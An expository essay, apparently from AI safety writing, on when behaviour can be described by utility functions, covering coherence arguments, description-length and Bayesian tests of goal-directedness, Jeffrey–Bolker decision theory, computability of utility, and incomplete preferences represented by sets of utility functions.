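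Even with sensible outcomes, a utility description rules out little if no outcome appears in more than one choice. The usual answers to the two Allais choices are inconsistent because the same sums, $2,400 and $2,500, appear in both choices. Suppose we change the second choice to a 34 per cent chance of $2,401 or a 33 per cent chance of $2,499. The usual answers now fit a function that gives $2,401 a utility of 0.9, nothing a utility of 0, and the other three sums a utility of 1. In the first choice, the certain $2,400 is worth 1 and the gamble 0.99. In the second, the chance of $2,499 is worth 0.33 and the chance of $2,401 is worth 0.34 × 0.9 = 0.306. This function is absurd, because it makes someone with $2,401 worse off than someone with $2,400. If we require that more money is never worse, $2,401 must be worth at least as much as $2,400, and $2,499 at most as much as $2,500, which makes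 the usual answers inconsistent again.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, bases a general reply on this kind of requirement. He calls a resource such as money a "measuring stick" of utility if amounts of it add up across decisions and more is better, all else equal. Someone who pays $1 to swap anchovy pizza for pepperoni, $1 to swap pepperoni for mushroom and $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy ends up with the original pizza and $3 less. No utility function over toppings fits these trades if more money is better for a given topping, though the person may enjoy swapping pizzas.

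The robot fails this test too. If each twitch uses a joule from its battery, twitching right and then back left returns the arm to where it started and leaves the battery two joules lower. If more charge is better, no utility function over arm positions can fit this behavior. We could say that the robot values the twitches themselves, but then we no longer treat energy as something it uses to move its arm to a better position.

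Wentworth's reply depends on knowing what the agent treats as a resource. For a bacterium searching for food, energy is an obvious candidate. A prediction that the bacterium will not waste energy could be wrong, and that would teach us something about bacteria. Wentworth admits that he has no general method for recognising resources in an unfamiliar world. Shah accepts that the assumptions are often easy to supply for a particular system, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The test has content when we are studying a particular system and can find out which resources are scarce for it.

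### Shorter than a list

One reason to use a utility function instead of a record of what the agent does is that it can be shorter. With 100 outcomes there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and recording which member of each pair an agent chooses takes 4,950 bits. If the choices are transitive and there are no ties, one ranking of the 100 outcomes contains the same information. There are about 2⁵²⁵ possible rankings, so writing one down takes about 525 bits. The difference is greater for lotteries, because there are infinitely many lotteries over 100 outcomes and 100 utilities are enough to compare them all.

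Most patterns of choice do not allow such a saving. Of the 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ ways to choose from the pairs, only about 2⁵²⁵ are transitive. So, provided we listed the outcomes beforehand, an agent whose choices fit a ranking is very unusual among possible agents.

Fernandez calls behaviour goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling an expected-utility maximiser. The twitching robot fails this test. If it twitches every second, a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts it perfectly. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and chooses the movement that scores 1 would make the same predictions but be much longer. A robot that twitches at random fails too, because each twitch takes one bit to record under any description, and a program that uses Shah's function needs all those bits as well as the instructions for maximising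 it.

Fernandez also considers how much effort a prediction takes. Someone with a chess program's source code could work out its next move by hand, but it is usually much easier to ask which move would help it win. This sense of efficiency depends on who is predicting. Shah objects that many people without technical training find it easiest to think of a laptop as pursuing goals, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. The length of the shortest program avoids this objection because it does not depend on what the laptop's owner knows.

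Description length depends on the programming language, though for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed number of bits. This difference hardly matters for a long record of behaviour. But if two languages can differ by 500 bits, we cannot tell from a hundred twitches whether the robot has a goal.

Another critic of Fernandez pointed out that the test is an awkward way to learn whether an AI will deceive us. To find out whether a utility function predicts the system well, we have to work out much of what the system does, and by then we could answer the deception question directly. This objection is fair if we need the whole policy before we can write the function, but it has less force if we can fit the function to some of the behaviour and use it to predict the rest.

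### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for AI agents and calls for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure whether a system has them.

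Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's distinction into a calculation. A device is a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a utility function with some rate of error in maximising it. A stone is easier to describe as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo reacts to the board without searching ahead, but describing it as a device means listing a huge number of weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes few words to state.

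Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal odds at the start. They spread the probability of "device" over many rules and the probability of "agent" over many goals and error rates. If D is the probability that the devices together give to the observed behaviour and G is the probability that the agents give to it, Bayes's rule makes the probability of an agent

G / (D + G)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The numbers below are −ln D and −ln G, so a lower number means a better prediction.

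| Movement of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

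The straight route favours an agent by odds of more than 900 to 1. The indirect route also favours an agent, because a simple reactive rule is unlikely to reach the blue balloon at all. So something can be an agent without being very good at getting what it wants.

The random triangle is the nearest thing in the experiment to the twitching robot. The method classifies it as a device with probability 0.92 and an agent with probability 0.08. Guessing each of the four directions with probability one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description's score. The 0.92 therefore means only that the device description is less bad than the agent description. Anyone who uses this method should check how well the winning description predicts, as well as which one wins.

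The result also depends on which goals and rules we allow. One triangle seemed to head for a balloon and then change its mind. With fixed goals, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3 and the triangle was classified as an agent. The triangle that turned at walls might have wanted to avoid them, but avoiding walls was not on the list of goals. For the nurse, someone would have to decide whether "wants an interesting job" is on the list.

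Extending the list of rules until devices include every possible computer program creates a different problem, because one of those programs is an interpreter that reads the description of an agent and carries it out. The device description can then exceed the agent description by at most the interpreter's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which weakens this equivalence. But then everything may look like an agent, because their method doesn't count the computation agents need to find the best action. To compensate, they propose penalising long utility functions twice as heavily. There seems to be no neutral setting, and David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame of reference.

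*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score with chance as its baseline. For a given utility function, it considers the most random policy at each level of success, from worst to best, and measures how much better the best of these predicts the agent's choices than guessing does. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two doors, one with cheese behind it. If it always finds the cheese, a model of a competent cheese-seeker predicts every choice, and the score is one bit per choice. If it finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is about 0.28 bits. At 50 per cent it is zero, which is also what the random robot would score for any goal.

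A mouse that finds the cheese only 20 per cent of the time also saves 0.28 bits, because its choices are just as predictable. One could instead give it a negative score because it is avoiding the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between an agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises its opposite. A saving in bits may be good evidence that some goal-based description is worth having, but it does not show what the agent wants.

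### Whether a complicated utility function is any use

People are the hardest cases, because their choices are quite regular but their utility functions, if they have any, would be enormous. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sotala (2010) accepted that an "insanely complex" function could in principle model a person's preferences, but thought the real question was which model is most useful. Sotala recommended looking at decision field theory, in which attention moves between possible results until one option has built up enough support to be chosen.

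For example, suppose option A pays 200 in one event and −200 in another, while B pays −500 in the first event and 500 in the second. If the events are equally likely, both options have an expected value of 0. Someone thinking about the first event sees A ahead by 700, while someone thinking about the second sees B ahead by the same amount. The theory predicts that the choice will vary with attention, and that people will take longer when they require more support for an option before choosing it. A utility function over the payoffs does not predict how long they take.

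On the same forum, one participant argued that utility functions are supposed to be simple, and that if someone's preferences have no simple pattern, we might as well talk about the preferences themselves. Another replied that even a complicated function lets us compare two agents' goals and reason about the parts of an agent that work the same way regardless of its goals.

The reply is right about agents who face the same outcomes. If the nurse and a colleague rank the same 100 jobs, we can compare their rankings, however irregular they are. Some results also hold for every utility function, such as the bound of ε + 2δ on what the nurse can lose by following a slightly mistaken adviser. But Shah's method produces a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does, so comparing the nurse's function with the colleague's only compares what they do.

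Defenders of utility functions also pointed out that a utility function for a human need not add much complexity. The shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour becomes a utility maximiser if we add a step that assigns 1 to the action it outputs and 0 to all others, then picks the action with the highest number. The new program is only slightly longer. Critics answered that the original program has already chosen the action before any utilities are assigned. This objection seems decisive against using the longer program as a predictor, because it makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

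A commenter on Sotala's post defended much simpler utility functions. Economists who assume that people are reasonably good at maximising something simple can predict that a rent ceiling will cause a shortage of flats. Sotala agreed that such models are useful in some situations, as long as people remember that they are simplifications.

In *Against utility functions* (2014), Qiaochu Yuan warned that people who think they know their own utility function may say bizarre things about what it implies they should do or, worse, do them. Yuan connected this with *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay about people who believe they have found the "amazingly simple utility function" that a superintelligent AI needs. Their functions are short but not closely connected with what people would choose. One reply to Yuan defended expected utility as an ideal but added that having the wrong values is often worse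 than being irrational, so nobody should act on a utility function without a good reason to think it is correct.

### Paying for errors

A utility description is useful to the extent that it predicts choices we did not use to build it and is shorter than a list of the agent's behaviour. Suppose we want to rank 100 jobs by asking the nurse to compare them two at a time. If her choices are transitive, a standard sorting method needs at most 573 questions. The ranking then predicts her answers to at least 4,377 questions we never asked.

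An imperfect ranking can still shorten the record. If it gets 5 per cent of the 4,950 choices wrong, specifying which ones takes about 1,420 bits, so the ranking and its list of errors together take about 1,945 bits, less than half of the full record. The saving disappears when the ranking gets about 31 per cent of the choices wrong. If the nurse had tossed a coin for every answer, even the best-fitting ranking and its errors would almost certainly take at least about as many bits to write down as her answers, and the ranking would predict her next answer no better than chance.

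## Valuing events without a function over whole worlds

The nurse's ranking of 100 jobs treats each job as an outcome, but a job can turn out in many ways. How much she values the clinic job depends on the city, her colleagues and the rest of her life. We could add these things to the description of the outcome, then add whatever they depend on, until each outcome was a complete history of the universe. Many people assume that a utility function must ultimately be defined over such histories. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that an agent can have coherent expected values without a function of this kind.

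### Utility as a function of physical worlds

Demski calls the view he rejects "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, such as the position and momentum of every particle. The reasoning is that a full list of facts about particles also settles every fact about larger things, such as nurses and cities.

The view also makes utility a function of worlds. This lets an agent care about things it will never observe, as a parent may care about what happens to her children after her death. It also means that anyone who knew everything about a world would know how good it was. But someone who values beauty would need a utility function that could detect beauty in a list of particle positions. The function would also have to change whenever physicists revised their account of what the universe is made of, whereas the nurse did not have to reconsider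 her preferences about the ward when she learned about quarks.

Finally, the view requires the utility function to be computable, on the grounds that an agent has to use it to make decisions. Given a description of a world and a margin of error ε, some program must be able to print a number within ε of the world's utility and then stop. Wentworth, commenting on Demski's post, doubts that making decisions requires calculating utilities. A general can tell that an action makes victory more likely without being able to calculate the probability of victory. Demski replies that an agent may learn such shortcuts from feedback, as the Go program AlphaGo did, but that something must then be able to score the finished game.

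Demski later admitted that he had made the view more extreme than necessary, since someone could believe that utility is a function of worlds without believing that it is computable. But his most interesting example comes from the computability requirement.

### A button with no deadline

Suppose pressing a button is worth 10, whenever the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a history as an endless string of digits, with 1 for each day the agent presses the button and 0 for every other day. Then 0001000… is worth 10, and the string of all zeros is worth −10.

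Suppose a program could calculate these values to within 1. Given the endless zeros, it would have to print a number between −11 and −9 and then stop. It can read only finitely many digits before stopping, say the first thousand. If we then give it a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, it reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, which is wrong by at least 19. So this utility function is not computable.

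The same reasoning limits every computable utility function. If the program stops after reading k digits, it prints the same number for all histories that begin with those digits, so their utilities can differ by at most 2ε. Events far enough in the future can therefore make only a small difference, which is a form of continuity. Lopez-Wild cites the general theorem that all computable functions are continuous. A button that lost value with time would meet this condition. For example, if pressing it on day n were worth −10 + 20/2ⁿ⁻¹, then after ten zeros the value of the history would have to lie between −10 and −9.98, whatever happened later.

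In the original button example, the preferences are uncomputable, as well as the utilities. An agent reading the endless zeros one digit at a time could never confirm that it preferred pressing the button on day 1 to the history it was reading. Lopez-Wild's theorem that computable preferences have a computable utility function therefore does not apply to this example.

One could conclude that these preferences are flawed. Waiting one more day never lowers the agent's utility, but waiting forever lowers it by 20, which is why this puzzle is called the procrastination paradox. Requiring computable utility rules the puzzle out. In a critical review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy finds discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, partly because they can leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is still worth −10. Pressing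 tomorrow is always better than pressing today, so no day is best, yet an agent that always waits gets the worst result. Demski does not want to rule out preferences that people might have. He suggests that such an agent should aim to limit its loss. For example, pressing on day 100 is worth 9.99, which is within 0.01 of anything the agent could achieve.

### Values for events

Demski's alternative is Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis and Davidson also used, together with a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Acts, outcomes and the weather are all events in this framework, such as "the nurse takes the clinic job" or "it rains on Monday". Each event that the agent considers possible has a probability P and a value V, which is the desirability in Karla's example. If exactly one of the events S_1, …, S_n must happen, then for any event A,

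V(A) = Σ V(A∧S_i) × P(S_i | A)

Here A∧S_i is the event that A and S_i both happen, and P(S_i | A) is the probability of S_i given A. The value of an event is therefore the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by how likely each one is.

The nurse's 0.7 for the clinic was already an average of this kind, over liking the city (worth 1) and disliking it (worth 0.5). We can divide these events further. Suppose that if she likes the city, she is equally likely to have a good manager (worth 1.1) or a bad one (worth 0.9). These average to 1, so the clinic is still worth 0.7. She could keep dividing events this way, but she never needs to reach a complete world. The equation requires her values at different levels of detail to agree, but she doesn't have to calculate the general ones from the most specific ones. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function,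 even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

Bolker proved that preferences between events have probabilities and values of this kind if they are complete, transitive and continuous and meet two further conditions, averaging and impartiality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Averaging requires that if the nurse prefers the ward to the clinic, she ranks "the ward or the clinic" between them. Impartiality concerns how likely events are. Suppose she is indifferent between two events that cannot both happen, and remains indifferent when we add the same better alternative to each. She must think the two events equally likely, because otherwise she would prefer to add the better alternative to the less likely one. Impartiality requires her to remain indifferent whichever alternative we add. Jeffrey conceded that the impartiality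 axiom "is there because we need it".

The theorem also assumes that any event can be divided into more specific ones, for example by whether some coin would land heads. A complete world would be an event that nothing could divide, so no event is a complete world. Alex Mennen objected in a comment that we can construct complete worlds anyway, as limits of more and more specific events. For example, the endless string of zeros is the limit of "no press by day 1", "no press by day 2" and so on. Demski accepts the construction, but thinks the computability problem is a reason not to treat utility as a function of such limits.

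Savage's theory requires preferences over acts that no one could perform, as the example of Karla's meteorite showed. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, favour Jeffrey and Bolker's framework partly because it excludes such acts. The framework also lets an agent have beliefs about what she herself will do, since "I will take the clinic job" is an event like any other. One commenter on their post objected that an event of probability zero need not be impossible. For example, each exact value of a physical constant might have probability zero, although the constant must have some value.

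### What the button is worth each day

The button shows how an agent can work with values for events when it cannot compute the utility of a history. Following Demski, suppose that the agent gives a chance of 1/2 to never pressing the button and a chance of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ to first pressing it on day n. That is 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on, which adds up to 1/2. After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total chance of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, compared with 1/2 for never. The chance of ever pressing is then

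2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / (2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

If this chance is p, the value of the agent's situation is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

These values satisfy the equation. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance of a press on day 1, which is worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of no press, which is worth −10/3. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. The agent can calculate every number in the table without examining an infinite history. If it is free to choose, it will press the button immediately, because pressing is worth 10 and waiting a day is worth −10/3.

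### How far preferences fix the numbers

An agent's preferences between events do not determine its probabilities and values completely, as the example of Karla and the snow showed. The button makes it possible to see how much freedom is left. Before day 1, the agent's overall situation has a value of 0. We can then choose a number c and replace P and V with

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A))

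With c = 0.05, the chance of ever pressing the button rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the value of ever pressing it falls from 10 to about 6.7. The chance of never pressing it falls to 0.25, and the value of never pressing it falls to −20. The overall value is still 0.75 × 6.7 − 0.25 × 20 = 0, allowing for rounding. One day without a press is now worth −4 instead of −3.3, but the events keep the same order because V′ always rises when V does.

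The new probabilities have to be positive, so with values between −10 and 10, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If the agent's values had neither an upper nor a lower limit, c would have to be 0 and the probabilities would be unique. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that two different probability functions on infinitely many events must rank at least one pair of events differently by likelihood. Here, one function makes pressing and never pressing equally likely, while the other makes pressing three times as likely as never pressing.

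This makes little difference to predicting the agent's choices, because both pairs of numbers imply the same preferences. They still do after the agent learns something, since learning that no press occurred on day 1 only restricts the agent to a more specific event. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to infer beliefs from preferences alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposed leaving out Bolker's theorem and taking probabilities and values as basic, with the equation for V as an axiom.

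### Correcting values by trading

No real agent could ensure that all its values satisfied Jeffrey's equation. Demski therefore proposes a weaker requirement based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which the traders are programs and the prices serve as probabilities. A trader that detects an inconsistency can profit from it, and its trades push the prices closer to consistency. In Demski's version, the traders also bet on values.

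Suppose the nurse still values the clinic at 0.7, but her chance of liking the city has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. Her other estimates now imply that the clinic is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A trader could sell the clinic at 0.7, buy its two possible outcomes for 0.65 and keep the difference. Such trades move the estimates closer together, and the traders who are best at finding inconsistencies gain money and influence. New evidence can arrive at any time, including a judgement about how good some imagined case would be. The agent may revise its values in any way that isn't too easy to exploit, and its estimates never have to settle into a finished function.

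Logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle. If waiting has some benefit, an agent that uses logical induction might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually do so. No finite number of days without a press refutes this belief, so a trader who bets against it may never collect. Demski acknowledges that people might strongly object if an AI system they built did this, and he leaves open how they could give it feedback to prevent the mistake.

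### A random program controls the button

Kosoy argues that moving from worlds to events does not solve the computability problem in general. The values in the table were easy to calculate because the chances of pressing followed a simple series. Suppose instead that someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each digit of its code, and that the button is pressed on day n if the program stops after n steps. We could easily simulate this by tossing the coins and running the program, but the initial value is 20p − 10, where p is the chance that the program ever stops. No program can compute p, which is a version of Chaitin's constant.

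To see why, suppose we knew the first k binary digits of p. We could run all programs side by side until the total probability of those that had stopped was within 2⁻ᵏ of p. Any program with k digits of code that was still running then would never stop, because its probability is 2⁻ᵏ and adding it would push the total above p. We could therefore find out whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this.

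The agent could still estimate p from below by running more programs for longer, and its estimates would approach p, but it would never know how close they were. An agent using logical induction would be in a similar position, and Demski had already conceded in the post that the method offers no guarantees about such questions. So values for events are computable only when the agent's beliefs are simple enough, and Kosoy questions how often an agent with an uncomputable utility function would have beliefs that simple.

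### Which events there are

Kosoy agrees that a utility function over physical configurations is a bad starting point. But she objects in her review that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework only hints at a solution, because it does not specify the language in which an agent describes events or how its values should respond to observations. She would keep the utility function and define it over the things an agent cares about, such as people. The agent would then use physics to describe in more detail how those things behave.

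Choosing a language is difficult even in the button example. Another commenter suggested recognising just two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed", which would make utility trivial to compute. Demski replied that the agent cannot observe which world it is in, since on any day it sees only whether it has pressed the button so far. We could instead start each history with an extra digit, with 1 meaning that the agent presses the button at some point, so that a program could read the utility from that digit. But the new language would contain a string, 1 followed by endless zeros, that describes no possible history.

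People also use several languages at once. Demski imagines someone trying to reconcile the values of classical economics, where only individuals have utility, with those of a hippie who values good energy and being on the same wavelength. Averaging two utility functions would not reconcile these outlooks, because they mostly concern different things. Reconciling them would take philosophical work that might never end. Kosoy replies that the difficulty arises because people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that a theory of ideal agents need not explain how those preferences change. That seems right, but it also means her theory does not supply a finished utility function for someone still trying to reconcile the two outlooks.

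Words like "today" cause a different problem. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* described an experiment that lasts seven days. Each day the participant chooses between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forgets her choice. The money is in a random envelope on the first day and afterwards in whichever envelope she did not choose the day before. If she assigns a probability of 1/2 to "the money is in envelope 1 today" and always chooses envelope 1, she might expect to win $350 in total. But she can win only on the first day, so she wins $50 on average. The commenter concluded that no probability for this statement makes sense. A coauthor of the post replied that "today" needs a precise meaning before we can treat the statement as an event.

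Jeffrey's equation gives the right answer for at least one version of this case. Suppose "today" is equally likely to be any of the seven days, and she knows she makes the same choice every time. The chance that the money is in envelope 1, given that she chooses it, is then 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. Seven choices at that chance are worth $50.

### Dividing events before choosing

An agent can also begin with a few broad events and split them into finer ones only when it needs to. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to agents that do this. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first each sees only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. When they consider how to divide it, they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange is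 better for both than either had expected.

An agent cannot know beforehand what it will discover, but London and Mohseni require its current value for an event to equal the average value it expects to assign after more thought. For example, the nurse values the ward at 1 and the clinic at 0.7, and she has not considered that the clinic would let her choose between day and night shifts. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to find that both shifts are worth 0.7 or that one is worth 1.2 and the other 0.2. If she gives the two shifts equal weight, the clinic's expected value is still 0.7. But in the second case she would choose the better shift over the ward, so thinking before choosing raises her expected value from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's values in this way has positive expected utility.

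The requirement rules out an agent who expects the clinic to seem better on reflection, since she should have raised its value already. It also assumes that she starts with a definite value for the clinic. The standard Jeffrey–Bolker framework assumes complete and consistent preferences, as a co-author of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* acknowledges. The nurse no longer needs to compare whole worlds, but she must still be able to compare any two events she has thought of.

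## Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions

A person may be unable to compare some options however long she thinks about them. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. She will take one if she has to, but that doesn't show that she finds them equally good. She may instead have a preferential gap, in which case a single utility function may be unable to represent her preferences, though a set of functions can.

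### Adding a dollar to the egg

We can tell a gap in her preferences from indifference by slightly improving one of the options. If she is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, adding an eleventh bill to either pot settles the choice. Similarly, if she finds the egg exactly as good as the album, and prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, transitivity requires her to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. But the extra dollar might not make her prefer the egg to the album. If it doesn't, she was not indifferent between them.

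In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls the improved option a sweetening and requires it to be certainly better in some respect the agent cares about. The test is uninformative if she doesn't care about a dollar. A large enough sweetening can also end a gap. For example, she would probably take the egg if it came with a million dollars.

We can sometimes run the test on choices alone. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, then refuses to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If she had been indifferent, she would have accepted the second swap, provided her tastes had not changed and swapping was no trouble.

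Philosophers reason about value in the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Some philosophers reply that one career may be better even if we don't know which. Others, including Broome, think that "at least as good as" is vague, like "bald", so there may be no definite answer. Ruth Chang holds that such options are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

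Similar explanations could apply to the woman with the egg. If she has a preference she hasn't discovered, a single utility function may describe her correctly, and more reflection might help her discover that preference. If her preference is vague, several functions may describe her equally well. If she has a gap in her preferences, each of those functions adds a preference she doesn't have. Her answers to the test could be the same in all three cases.

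### Two functions and their average

Suppose she prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. If equal numbers represent a lack of preference, a utility function has to give B the same number as both A and A−. But it also has to give A a higher number than A−, which is impossible.

We could set a weaker requirement, that the function only has to give a higher number to whichever option she prefers. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed such a theory for lotteries. Assigning 3, 2 and 1 to A, B and A− would meet this requirement, but so would assigning 2, 3 and 1. Both assignments rank the album against the egg, although she does not.

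A set of functions avoids this. She finds X at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y. She strictly prefers X if, in addition, at least one function gives it a higher number. Here are two functions that fit her preferences, along with their average:

| | u₁ | u₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (egg and a dollar) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A− (egg) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
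| B (album) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Both functions rank A above A−. They rank B differently against A and against A−, so she has a gap in each case. But their average ranks A first, B second and A− last. Anyone who replaced the two functions with their average would conclude that she prefers the album to the egg, and that a dollar is enough to reverse that preference.

The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying u₂ by 4 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the averages become 3 for A, 0.5 for A− and 4 for B, which puts the album first. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, the album comes first when w is below 1/3, second when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and last when w is above 2/3. Only the preference for A over A− holds for all weights.

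The two functions do settle some choices that involve the album. A lottery with a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.4 chance of B has an expected utility of 1.2 on u₁ and 1.4 on u₂, whereas A− has 1 and 0. She therefore prefers the lottery to A−, even though the lottery might give her the album, which she cannot rank against A−.

### When a set of functions exists

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness themselves, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann went further and called it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out what remains of expected utility if we drop it. Their theorem applies when the prizes form a compact metric space. Every finite set of prizes meets this condition,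 and so does the set of all sums of money from £0 to £1 million. The preferences must satisfy three requirements:

- Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and preferences are transitive.
- Independence holds as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but for ≽ as well as ≻, and also when we remove a shared part from two lotteries instead of adding one.
- Continuity: if one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p ≽ q.

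Preferences satisfy these requirements if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u.

The three prizes A, A− and B show why this works. Independence implies that only the difference between two lotteries matters. Subtracting the probabilities in q from those in p gives three numbers that add up to zero, so we can plot the change from q to p as a point on a plane. The points that count as improvements form a wedge. A single utility function divides the plane in half, with improvements on one side, and the wedge is where the improvement halves for u₁ and u₂ overlap. Completeness would require every change or its reverse to count as an improvement, so the wedge would widen to at least half the plane and one function would be enough. With more prizes, the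 plane becomes a higher-dimensional space, and we may need infinitely many functions.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Leonetti (2022) explains in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* that two sets do so exactly when they generate the same larger set by taking positive multiples, adding constants, and taking weighted averages and limits. So we could add the average of u₁ and u₂ to the woman's set without changing her preferences, but it would be a mistake to replace u₁ and u₂ with their average.

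Leonetti also proves a version of the theorem for lotteries with finitely many possible results, drawn from a finite or infinite list of outcomes. If the outcomes can't all be listed, even in an infinite list, some preferences meet the corresponding requirements but no set of functions represents them, though this hardly matters for a simple choice such as one between an egg and an album.

A more practical difficulty concerns gambles that depend on the same event. Suppose we toss a fair coin. One gamble gives her the egg and a dollar on heads and the album on tails. Another gives her the album on heads and the egg alone on tails. The first has the higher expected utility on both functions (1 against 0.5 on u₁, and 1.5 against 1 on u₂), so she should prefer it. But if the coin lands heads, she doesn't prefer the egg and a dollar to the album, and if it lands tails, she doesn't prefer the album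 to the egg.

Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that conflict here. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. Both gambles have an even chance of the album, and the first offers the better version of the egg, so she must prefer the first. Under Statewise Maximality, she need not rank a gamble lower if it is sure not to give her an outcome she considers worse, so she may decline to rank the second lower. The set of functions agrees with Stochastic Dominance because a lottery is defined only by the chance of each prize, not by which side of the coin produces it.

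### A committee with vetoes

A set of utility functions can also describe several agents who must act together. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a committee that chooses pizza toppings. One member wants pepperoni, with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, with or without pepperoni. Either can veto a change. If they have plain cheese, they accept either topping. Once they have one topping, they refuse to swap it for the other, so the first offer determines what they eat unless someone offers both toppings together.

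Wentworth objects to assigning utilities to the toppings as if the committee secretly preferred pepperoni or mushrooms, because it has no hidden preference between them. It tends to keep the topping it has, and a single function over toppings leaves this out. He argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over finitely many options if they contain no cycles. The minimum number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza.

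Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where a trade happens only if nobody involved loses by it. Each trader's wealth depends on past trades, so a market can hold different portfolios at the same prices. He concludes that a market has no single utility function, even if nobody can exploit it. A reader who reviewed the economics literature found no general proof of this but thought it would not be hard to show informally.

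The committee model leaves some choices open. If someone offers a committee with plain cheese a choice between pepperoni and mushrooms, both members want to accept something, but the vetoes don't determine which topping they take. Wentworth accepts this and says the choice depends on how the committee works internally.

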